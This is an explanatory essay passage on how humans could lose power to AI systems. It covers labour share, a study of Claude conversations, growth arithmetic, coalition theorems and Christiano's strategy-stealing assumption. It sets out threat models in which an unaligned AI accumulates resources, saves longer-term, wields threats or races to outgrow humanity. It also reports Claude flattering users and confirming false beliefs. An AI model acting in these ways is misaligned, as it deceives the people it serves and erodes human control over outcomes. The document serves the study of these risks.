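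An evaluator who counts the interests of those minds equally might approve of the government's decision. Duvenaud replies that humans should stay in control and decide such things for themselves. If humans concluded that other beings deserved most of the universe, they could give it to those beings. He is in effect arguing for flexible influence, judged by what humans would prefer on reflection. Wiblin pointed out that this argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks that some things are valuable whatever humans believe, or that the preferences of conscious machines count too.

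### Labour, directing values and valued things

Joseph Carlsmith draws a distinction that helps to test the argument for gradual disempowerment. He separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things that those values favour. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. In everyday life these often coincide, because most people work at least partly to support themselves. With AI they could come apart:

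| Situation | Who does the work | Whose values direct it | What those values favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family with obedient AI assistants | AI systems | The family's | The family and its projects |
| An AI-run factory with human workers | Humans | An AI system's | Paperclips |
| A comfortable reserve for humans | AI systems | An AI system's | Humans |

Influence over outcomes lies with the people whose values set the direction. The family has it even if none of them works. The residents of the reserve have none, however well the AI system looks after them, so in Barry's terms they are merely lucky. The factory workers have only as much influence as they can get by threatening to stop work.

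Workers' ability to withhold their labour is central to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Carlsmith agrees with them that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job, but he points out that human values could still direct what the machines do. People would lose influence along with their jobs only if that influence had depended on their ability to withhold their work. This is largely true of wage earners with no property, but shareholders rely more on property law, and voters on elections. The argument is therefore most convincing where people own little and elections are weak. It needs further steps to show that shareholders and voters would lose their influence too.

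One such step is that people may stop understanding enough to give useful orders. Duvenaud expects politicians to end up passing on the advice of AI systems, which may at first make them better at representing voters. A minister who signs whatever her AI adviser drafts still has the legal power to refuse. But if she can no longer tell a good draft from a bad one, she is like Goldman's man, who stands at a locked safe and doesn't know the combination.

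Carlsmith's distinction is also harder to apply if the values directing the AI change. For example, an assistant that talks to its owner every day may influence what she believes and wants, and then obey her perfectly.

### Labour's share and the work that AI does

The economic indicator that writers on AI mention most often is labour's share of national income, the part paid to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. If it fell to 30%, we would know that human work earned a smaller part of the total, but not who controlled the rest. If the workers also owned the machines that replaced them, their total income might not fall. Like any measure in money, the indicator counts work at the price buyers pay for it, which gives the values of rich buyers more weight. It also leaves out unpaid work, such as a father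 looking after his own children.

Consumer spending, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 70% of the American economy, is a better guide to whose wants determine what gets produced. Wages may be a poor early warning because, in a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

To measure control more directly, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Even these figures would measure how power is used rather than who has it. For example, a board may accept 99 of an AI system's 100 recommendations after checking each one carefully, or because it no longer knows how to check them.

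A company could also measure how much of its own work AI systems do. An AI developer might find, for example, that its models write four-fifths of its code and lead a third of its research projects.

The figure for code measures labour. Engineers can still decide what to build and reject what the models write. When models lead research, they sound closer to directing the work, but people may still choose the questions and decide what to do with the results. To measure the models' power in Dahl's sense, one would have to compare what the company does now with what it would have done without their contributions. It would also help to know what happens when a model and an engineer disagree.

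Neither figure is based on an explicit set of values, but whoever chooses what to count is judging what matters. If the company counts lines of code, it gives a change to a button's colour the same weight as an equally long change to how the next model learns.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

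They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she does not really believe this. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but the public comment she asks the assistant to draft fails to express her position.

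Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so it does not measure power-to. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is empowered, while a millionaire who acts on an assistant's false information is not. The woman with the forest could have written her own comment, but she counts as disempowered because the one she submitted was not what she meant. The user herself is the evaluator, and by her values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, which brings their standard close to preferences on reflection.

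A single conversation rarely reveals anyone's lasting principles, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Even a doctor who always acts in her patient's interests has this potential, because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness.

One Claude model first removed conversations that were very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable Claude model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe, for example, if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level, though that is a generous test with only four levels.

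Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations sought personal guidance.

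Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no clear cases of distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not notice that an assistant has misled them, or may not tell it when they do.

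The figures for potential may also overstate the loss of power. Someone who repeatedly asks "what should I do?" can receive a high rating even if the advice suits her values. She may be delegating deliberately, like the shop owner who hires a manager and can dismiss him at any time. The study also has no comparison group, and Dahl's formula requires an estimate of what people would have done without Claude. A friend, a horoscope or an internet forum might have given them the same encouragement. The researchers also did not measure how often Claude corrected a false belief or helped someone to act on her values.

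The losses they did find were not obviously gains for Claude. It most often risked distorting users' beliefs through flattering agreement with what they already thought. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are spying on him, and Claude assures him that he is right. If he would otherwise have dropped the idea, Claude has had power over him in Dahl's sense. This reduces his power-to, meaning his ability to get what he wants, without increasing Claude's or anyone else's.

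Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, different people had begun to use or rate it, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

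Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, often because they already regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A company that used approval to measure how well Claude empowered people would therefore count some of its worst failures as successes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts that invited disempowering answers, the frequency of such answers changed little when the researchers chose the ones the model scored highest.

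## Growth rates and the argument that a majority can keep its share

If people hand a tenth of their power to AI systems by mistake, their share a century later will depend on how fast each side's power grows. The arithmetic is easiest with money, because a share of money has a definite meaning, which a share of power often lacks.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* imagines an investor with $100 who mistakenly gives $50 to a competing firm and can't get it back. The firm triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles his. In general, suppose one party starts with a share s of the total and multiplies its wealth by a each year, while the other multiplies its wealth by b. After t years, the first party's share is

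s × a^t / (s × a^t + (1 − s) × b^t).

With a = 3 and b = 2, the firm's wealth grows by half every year relative to the investor's:

| Years | Firm's share, from a 50% start | Firm's share, from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% |
| 6 | 92% | 56% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% |

Even if the firm starts with only 10% of the total wealth, its share passes half in the sixth year. The investor never gets poorer. After ten years his $50 has grown to $51,200, which is plenty if he only wants to live comfortably. But the firm has nearly $3 million, so it can outbid him at any auction.

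A smaller gap in growth rates has the same effect more slowly. If two parties start out equal and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the faster one holds 90% of their combined total after about 225 years and 99% after about 471.

Two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares for ever. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster, because AI had made it possible to turn output into more labour, which then produces more output. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

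Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

after t years, where k is the same for everyone. Take two economies of size 60 and 40, and set k at 1/6,000. After 50 years they have grown to 120 and 60, so the larger one has 67% of the total. After 90 years it has 86%, and after 99 years 98%. The formula breaks down at 100 years, when the larger economy would become infinite. Both economies follow the same rule, and the larger one pulls ahead only because it started larger.

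Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so in this model a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Countries that are behind can also copy technologies that the leader worked hard to invent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

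This kind of growth would favour humans as long as they held most of the power and acted as one bloc, but the bloc might split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

### Patience and accuracy in markets

Economists ask a related question about which investors end up with most of the wealth. According to one old idea, markets favour people with accurate beliefs, because people with inaccurate ones keep losing money to them on bad bets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that this is partly true. Under certain conditions, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on how patient she is and how accurate her beliefs are, and not on her attitude to risk.

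In *The Market Organism* (2006), they combine patience and accuracy into a survival index. For a world in which each year's events are independent of the last, it is

index = log β − Σ p log(p/q).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight she gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's. The sum runs over all the events that could happen in a year, p is an event's true probability, and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is 0 if her beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning that her consumption shrinks towards zero.

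Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and traders can bet on the weather. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, a trader reinvests a fraction β of her wealth every year. One trader knows the true odds and reinvests 95%. Another reinvests 98% but thinks the chance of a wet year is 60%. With natural logarithms, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth even though he is wrong about the odds. If he thought the chance was 70%, his index would be −0.107, and she would survive instead.

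The theorem requires complete markets, in which people can buy a security that pays out in any event they want to bet on. It also requires the total supply of goods to stay within fixed limits, or at least not to grow too quickly, so it may not apply to an economy growing explosively because of AI. When markets are incomplete, the result can fail. In one of Blume and Eas­ley's examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and so comes to dominate the market. Coury and Sciubba found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth, however patient the traders are.

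Patience may matter more after AI automates all work. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that accumulating capital has so far limited its own effect on inequality, because when the rich buy more machines, each machine earns less and the workers who operate them earn more. If robots could do all the work, wages would no longer rise in this way. Without heavy taxes on capital, the rich people who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything. An AI system whose goals concern only the distant future could save more than any of them.

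### Taylor's theorem on coalitions

The argument that humans can nevertheless keep up rests on symmetry. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund with a million dollars that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds the size of the competitor, each following the competitor's strategy. All ten should then expect the same returns, so the original owner should keep about 90% of the wealth. Similarly, if humanity lost a tenth of its power to an AI system, it could divide into nine groups that each copied the system's strategy.

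Dividing into equal groups matters because the best strategy can depend on size. The Kelly criterion is a betting rule that makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Lo, Orr and Zhang, in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, found that an investor who wants to be rich relative to others should depart from this rule, and that how far depends on how rich the investor already is. A strategy that suits someone with a tenth of the wealth may therefore be wrong for someone with nine-tenths, but each of the nine funds can use it.

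Jessica Taylor proved a more exact version of the symmetry argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action, and the players then receive nonnegative shares of a prize that add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and can also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

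Taylor's theorem applies to a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

Suppose a coalition has 90 of 100 players. It divides into nine groups of ten, and each group independently chooses its actions by the same random method as the ten outsiders. The outsiders and the nine groups are interchangeable, so all ten groups have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 1, each group's expected share is 1/10 and the coalition's is 9/10. If the numbers don't divide evenly, the leftover players can do anything, since their shares cannot be negative. The coalition doesn't need to know the unknown fact, because if the outsiders' method relies on a bad guess about it, every group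 makes the same kind of guess.

Some majorities can't secure a share of the prize in proportion to their size, as one commenter realised after first thinking that Taylor's theorem only said something obvious. Taylor had agreed that it was unsurprising for a majority to expect a proportional share. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour divide the prize equally. Two players work together, one picking red and the other blue. If the other three all pick blue, red wins and the pair gets everything. If two of them pick blue and one picks red, red still wins, but the pair gets half. The same holds with the colours swapped, so the pair always gets at least half, and the other three-fifths of the players can secure only half. This is exactly the share that Taylor's theorem guarantees them, with k = 2.

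A minority has no such protection. Taylor describes a game in which players each pick a number, and those who picked the most popular number divide the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100, the outsiders can only guess, and their expected share of the prize is at most 1%, even if they make up 49% of the players. If AI systems came to hold most of the power and acted together, humans could not rely on symmetry to keep their remaining power.

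Taylor points out that the theorem only requires the members of each small group to coordinate with one another, just as the outsiders do. The majority doesn't have to keep better secrets than the minority, which matters if a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

A harder problem is that real strategies depend on the position of whoever uses them. If a rival gets rich by damming the river on its land, a group in the desert can't do the same. Taylor suggests treating each action as a general method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for getting resources, such as "find the cheapest local source of energy", but says it is not obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour as such a method.

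The theorem also concerns expected shares, and a coalition with a high expected share can still risk losing everything. If the winner takes everything and all ten groups are equally likely to win, the coalition's expected share is 90%, but it has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with nothing. In Blume and Easley's model, even evenly matched traders can have very unequal wealth. Suppose two equally patient traders start with the same wealth, and one thinks wet years have a 60% chance while the other thinks 40%. If the true chance is 50%, their survival indices are equal. Each wet year multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 1.5, and each dry year divides it by 1.5. After ten more wet years than dry ones, the first trader holds 98% of their combined wealth, the same share that the firm reached by tripling its money for ten years. Neither trader vanishes in this model,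 but each has almost nothing for part of the time.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applies Taylor's argument to a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then each should expect to end up with at least as much influence as the AI. With 100 parties in all, the AI can expect at most 1% of the influence, which leaves at least 99% for humans.

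The step that needs defending is that each group can do as well as the AI. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The assumption would offer humans no reassurance if a single AI system already controlled 60% of the world's resources, because no human group would be of similar size.

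The word "stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that always won. The player who goes first could make any opening move, pretend it had not happened, and follow that strategy as if she were going second. An extra mark on the board can never hurt her, so she would always win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player "steals" by using a strategy that would have been available to the second player, not by copying moves she has watched an opponent make.

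Christiano uses the word in this sense. Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that humans and their AI systems could neither observe nor understand. Christiano replied that he was "not imagining that the aligned AI literally observes and copies" anything. He expected the aligned AI to find its own strategy, using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used. He gave much the same answer to Wei Dai's worry that an AI might deliberately adopt a strange belief to trick a system that imitates it. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a less misleading name.

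This makes the argument less vulnerable to secrecy, but also less supported by Taylor's theorem. In the theorem, the groups choose their actions by the same method as the outsiders, so symmetry proves that they do equally well. If human groups instead use different strategies, symmetry no longer proves this, and Christiano has to assume it. Only the last step of the proof remains, in which 100 shares add up to 100% and the AI's share is no larger than the others.

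### What the argument has to assume

That last step works only if the contest is constant-sum, meaning that the parties' payoffs always add up to the same total, as Lukas Finnveden points out in the discussion of Christiano's post. Otherwise, a party that matches its rival can keep its share while the total shrinks. Suppose 100 parties, 99 of them human groups, fight over an orchard and burn down half of it. The human groups may still hold 99% of the surviving trees, but that is only 49.5% of the original orchard.

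Parties of the same size must also have the same opportunities, which is often not true of humans. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. The hedge fund that divides into nine would lose some of these advantages, but none of its parts would be smaller than the competitor. Eight billion people with separate savings accounts would be in a much worse position, because hardly any of them could make the investments open to an AI system with 1% of the world's wealth.

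Someone on the human side must also understand a strategy well enough to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that the understanding required depends on skill. Suppose a fund makes money by training a machine-learning model on old financial data. A rival that knows only this needs good engineers to do the same. If the rival also had the fund's source code and data, poor engineers could be enough. A very skilled rival might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible.

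Forethought notes that companies and countries have often managed to copy each other. For example, the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model, used training techniques that they had copied from American companies and improved. But they were about as capable as the people they copied, whereas unaided humans would be unlikely to match a planner far more intelligent than they are. Christiano's argument is about humans aided by AI systems that work for them and are as good at finding strategies as the unaligned ones. It therefore depends on researchers being able to align AI systems without making them less effective, and he names alignment as the most obvious way for the assumption to fail.

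Finally, people must be able to turn a plan for a fixed goal into a plan for flexible influence. Suppose an AI system that wants paperclips plans to buy a desert, cover it with solar panels, use the electricity to run factories, and eventually turn everything it owns into paperclips. A human group could follow the same plan until the last step and then decide what the factories should make. Wei Dai objected that an AI working for people who don't yet know what they want has no final goal to plan for, so it can't literally use the same procedure as the paperclip maker. Christiano agreed that his assumption had to cover this case, which means assuming that good plans for affecting the distant future "can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence".

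### A false assumption that may still be useful

Christiano doesn't believe the assumption is strictly true, and his post lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, some goals may be easier to pursue than others, and people want things besides influence, such as staying alive. He still considers it a useful approximation because he thinks the long-run future will depend largely on how much influence different values have. Someone proposing a way to align AI could then argue that their proposal would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held, and treat each way the assumption might fail as a separate problem.

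Wei Dai thought "assumption" was the wrong word, since Christiano was proposing a goal: to make the statement true. He added that the goal is worth pursuing only if it is achievable and if matching the AI's influence would get people most of what they want. Otherwise it might be better to build enough of a lead to prevent unaligned AI systems from ever appearing, or to persuade governments to prevent them together. Christiano replied that he had meant something one could assume for the sake of argument, but would welcome a better name for the goal.

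The accuracy of the approximation depends on whether its errors compound. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's power. If some advantage doubles its power once, and it then grows at the same rate as everyone else, it will keep a share of about 2%. If its power instead grows by 10% a year relative to human power, it will hold more than half of the world's power in the 49th year. With an advantage of 1% a year, this will take about 462 years, unless growth ends before then.

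Christiano treats an AI's greater concern for the distant future as a one-time advantage. He is right if people set aside a fund for the long term and reinvest all of it, as the AI would. But if people spend 5% of their fund each year while the AI spends only 2%, their share of the wealth falls every year, like that of Blume and Easley's less patient trader. Even if both sides earn the same returns, an AI that starts with 1% of the wealth will own more than half of it after 148 years.

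## Power-growing strategies that humans cannot copy

An AI system that saves more of its wealth than people do will gain on them even if they know about every investment it makes. Christiano listed this as one of eleven ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden grouped nine of them by the premise they break: influence may be easier to gain for some goals than for others, people may want things besides influence, or the contest may not be constant-sum. Some of the nine break more than one premise. He left out the drift of values from one generation to the next and the influence people might have through simulated worlds.

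### Goals that are easier to pursue

Developers can train an AI system more easily when they can check whether it achieves its goal. A fund manager can check a trading system against each day's profits. A charity that wants children to grow up wise would have to wait twenty years, and its trustees might still disagree about whether it had succeeded. If the fund and the charity start with the same money, the fund will probably get the more effective AI. Even if the charity knew exactly how the fund trained its system, it would have nothing comparable to daily profits to train its own on.

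Institutions, too, struggle to reward results that are hard to measure. A company can pay its sales staff by the sale, but a school has no good way to pay teachers for making pupils wiser. Simple goals also help agents work together. AI systems that all want paperclips will agree on how to use a factory, while people may quarrel over it and spend part of their wealth protecting themselves from one another.

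Flexible influence has a drawback, because someone has to be alive later to decide how to use it. A machine with the goal of making paperclips doesn't need such a person. People can also be persuaded, so as long as human opinion affects who gets resources, values that are easy to argue for may spread and leave other values with less influence.

Joseph Carlsmith added to this list in a talk in July 2025. A system that doesn't care whether its successors share its values doesn't have to spend effort making sure they do. Agents that never stop to ask whether they are making a mistake may outpace those that do. People who refuse to lie or steal will not copy a rival whose strategy depends on both, so their share of power shrinks, even though Braham and Holler would call them unwilling rather than unable to copy it.

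One commenter on the talk worried that a race to launch space probes would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first. Flexible influence is supposed to avoid this, since people could launch now and decide later what to build. That works only if people can still control the probes once the probes are far away.

All of these comparisons measure power by the resources each side ends up with. This is fair when one side gains more of everything, but it can mislead when the two sides want different things from the same resources, as with the botanist and the paperclip maker.

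### What people want besides influence

Suppose an AI system holds 1% of the world's resources and saves all of it for the long-run future, while humans hold the other 99% and save a tenth of it. Humans then save 9.9% of the world's resources to the AI's 1%, so the AI holds 1/10.9, or about 9%, of all long-term savings. It will keep that share if both funds grow at the same rate. If humans saved only a hundredth, the AI would hold slightly more than half.

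The 9% is a share of long-run influence only. Humans used the other nine-tenths of their resources to live well, which is a good use of power to anyone who cares about the present but a waste to an evaluator who cares only about the distant future. Christiano mostly expects such differences to have little effect on the numbers, because people's short-term wants are largely compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, but he says he is not confident about this.

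Survival is a harder case. People hold the values that determine how humanity should use its resources, and much of what they value is people themselves. Christiano thinks it may be hard to separate these two roles. Suppose an AI system threatens to release a deadly virus. A few thousand people in a sealed bunker might be enough to preserve human values and decide later how to use whatever humans still own. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mentions something like this as an unpleasant step that strategy-stealing might require, with the people in the bunker also limiting their exposure to outside ideas. But people want the other eight billion to live too, and protecting all of them would take far more resources.

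A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can leave copies of itself in several places and has nobody else to protect. If a virus killed everyone outside a bunker, the survivors might still control as much of the long-run future as humanity did before, but nearly everything would be lost by the values of the people who died. Christiano's assumption could therefore hold literally even in a catastrophe.

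### The button game

A contest stops being constant-sum when the parties can destroy something they both want. Finnveden lists three consequences. Someone can threaten destruction as a bargaining tool. Groups that want others to have less can try to shrink the total. Small groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as preventing extinction, so they can keep their money and let larger groups pay.

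In April 2026 Wei Dai illustrated the danger of threats with a game between two players, A and B. At most one can win, and both may lose. Their utilities are:

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B's utility | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Player A would like to win but would be fairly content if player B won. B thinks A winning is as bad as both losing. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. The button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, except that B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

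We can solve the game by starting with B's move. Pressing gives B 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, passing gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering gives 0, so B will press. A can predict that if A passes, B will press, leaving A with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing gives A 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering gives A 2, so A surrenders at once and B wins without anyone pressing the button or running any risk.

A had the same button and the first chance to press it. A loses only because A would rather see B win than risk ruin. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press the button. So A could copy B's strategy, but doing so would make things worse by A's own values.

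On Braham and Holler's account, the two players' options differ only in who moves first, so B's advantage comes from what A believes about B's values rather than from having more options. Gaddafi's options similarly depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted. B could get the same result by convincingly pretending not to care about ruin. But the threat works only if A has time to give in. If B moved first, B would press the button, because passing would lead A to pass too and leave B with 1.5 instead of 1.8. Once B pressed it, A would be certain to lose and B would have a 40% chance of losing too.

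Wei Dai found it strange that so many AI safety researchers take the assumption seriously when technological races are obviously not constant-sum. One reply was that only about two of Christiano's eleven failures depend on races not being constant-sum, and that people who use the assumption generally look for specific reasons it might fail and try to estimate how much each matters.

### A race for a second galaxy

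Greenblatt defended the assumption for the case where people have solved alignment almost completely. He argued that the contest is then mostly constant-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, because such people mostly want long-run resources, and one party's share of those leaves less for the others. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached and that somebody might be able to start.

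Wei Dai answered that even the possibility of a large war means the game is not constant-sum. The value of resources might also grow faster than their quantity. If it grew with the square of the quantity, two parties who split everything equally would each get a quarter of the possible value. If they tossed a coin for the whole instead, each would get half on average.

The main disagreement was about space colonization. Wei Dai drew on the economist Robin Hanson's idea that colonists racing to claim the universe may burn much of it on the way. Greenblatt guessed that even without any agreement they would burn only a small fraction, because a tiny share of their resources could send huge numbers of probes at nearly the highest possible speed. Wei Dai objected that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light.

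Both claims are true, and the arithmetic supports Greenblatt on the value of speed. Raising a probe from 99.99% to 99.999% of the speed of light takes about 3.2 times as much energy, but on a journey of a billion light years the probe would arrive only about 90,000 years earlier. After another participant made a similar point, Wei Dai accepted that extra speed eventually gains little, but argued that each side could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

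He then offered a model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning some of what they own. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burnt. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

A should keep burning until burning one more unit would win only one unit back, which happens when b / (a + b)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so a = b, and each burns 1/4 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy, they would have had 1 each.

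Both players in this race match each other perfectly and keep equal shares. Strategy-stealing therefore works if power means a share of what remains, but not if it means how much each player can achieve, because a quarter of the two galaxies is gone.

Adding more players makes the problem worse. If 100 equal parties share the first galaxy and each looks after only itself, each will burn 99% of what it owns. According to the symmetry argument, humans should divide into 99 groups that each behave like the AI, but in this model doing so would destroy almost the whole first galaxy.

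Suppose instead that humans act as one party with 99% of the first galaxy and an AI system has 1%. The AI's best strategy is to burn everything it has, 0.01 of a galaxy. The humans' best reply is to burn 0.09, so the AI wins a tenth of the second galaxy. Its share of everything left rises from 1% to about 5%. Humans could hold the AI to 1% of the second galaxy by burning all they own, but they would finish with only 0.99 of a galaxy, whereas letting their share fall leaves them with 1.8.

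The model assumes that burning more always wins substantially more. If each side's share depended on the tenth root of what it burnt, two equal players would each burn only 5% of their holdings, which is close to Greenblatt's view. Nobody in the exchange settled which assumption fits real space travel. Greenblatt also expected the parties to negotiate a way out of such a race. Wei Dai replied that negotiation also succeeds in the button game, but the more cautious player still loses.

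### Values that favour growth alone

In the race for the second galaxy, both players would welcome an agreement that forced them to slow down. Arms races are often similar, since each country would prefer that all of them had smaller arsenals and spent the savings on something else. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such problems because everyone involved wants to solve them and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

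He worries more about agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he called "locusts" in the talk, a name he later regretted. Suppose burning an entire galaxy would let its owner travel to the next one 1% faster. People would refuse because they would rather live in the galaxy, and a paperclip maker would refuse because it would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips. The two could agree that neither should do it. An agent that values only growth would burn the galaxy, and on a journey of a billion years it would arrive about ten million years before its rivals.

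Bargaining doesn't remove the problem, because this agent wants the waste that others want to prevent. The same is true in an arms race against an agent that enjoys building weapons. People might be able to offer the first agent some territory in exchange for leaving the rest alone, but it would burn the territory they gave it.

Whether such an agent is gaining power depends on the measure. It reaches more galaxies than anyone else, and by its own values it is doing as well as possible. But it has little flexible influence over the places it has passed through, because it has left nothing there to use. By human values, its power is almost entirely the ability to destroy.

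Carlsmith admits that this example is slightly unfair, because he can search through all possible values for ones that would beat his own. It would be surprising if no value system had an advantage over human ones. So it matters whether real competition would produce agents of this kind. He thinks it might do so gradually, since agents that start to want growth for its own sake may outcompete those that want it only as a means. He is less sure how bad the result would be, because agents that build spaceships have to be intelligent and might be conscious, but he thinks there is enough risk of a terrible outcome that people should not simply allow it.

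The danger also depends on whether territory in space is easier to attack or to defend. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, because everything is far apart and whoever arrives first can prepare. On that view, doing nothing about growth-only agents would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that vacuum decay or other chain reactions could destroy far more than an ordinary attack.

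### An AI that serves some goals better than others

Even an AI system that faithfully tries to do what its owner wants could shift influence from some of its owner's values to others. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger imagines one that works for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to go well. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other aims, because profit is easy to measure, he may give it a great deal of influence for that purpose without realising that the other aims will lose out in the long run. Even if he does realise, competition from companies with similar systems may force him to give it that influence anyway.

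In 2020, Hubinger proposed a test of whether a training method is compatible with strategy-stealing. It is compatible if the systems it produces have nearly the same optimisation power whichever goal the developers train them for. He measures that power in bits, adapting Yudkowsky's measure to apply to a whole system instead of a single result. All the available actions are ranked by how well they serve the goal, and q is the smallest fraction for which an action picked at random from the best q does at least as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power is then −log₂ q.

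Suppose a method produces a system with 10 bits when the goal is profit and one with 4 bits when the goal is a family's safety. Hubinger measures how much such figures vary by their standard deviation, which here is 3. A second method that produces 3 bits for each goal has a standard deviation of 0 and passes perfectly, although it is worse at both. An owner with no competitors might sensibly prefer the first method, as long as he could limit how much influence the profit-making system gained.

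Hubinger's earlier version, in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), calculates how much an AI system would increase the expected value of each goal compared with doing nothing, then measures how much these increases vary across goals. It adapts a measure by Turner and colleagues, who instead average the size of the changes. A commenter pointed out that no AI can advance some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines. Even an impartial system would therefore look biased towards goals it can advance, such as making paperclips.

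The version in bits deals with this better because it compares a system only with other actions that serve the same goal, so a system can score high even when the goal is hard to achieve. If all actions do equally badly, however, there is no smallest q, and Hubinger has to exclude such goals.

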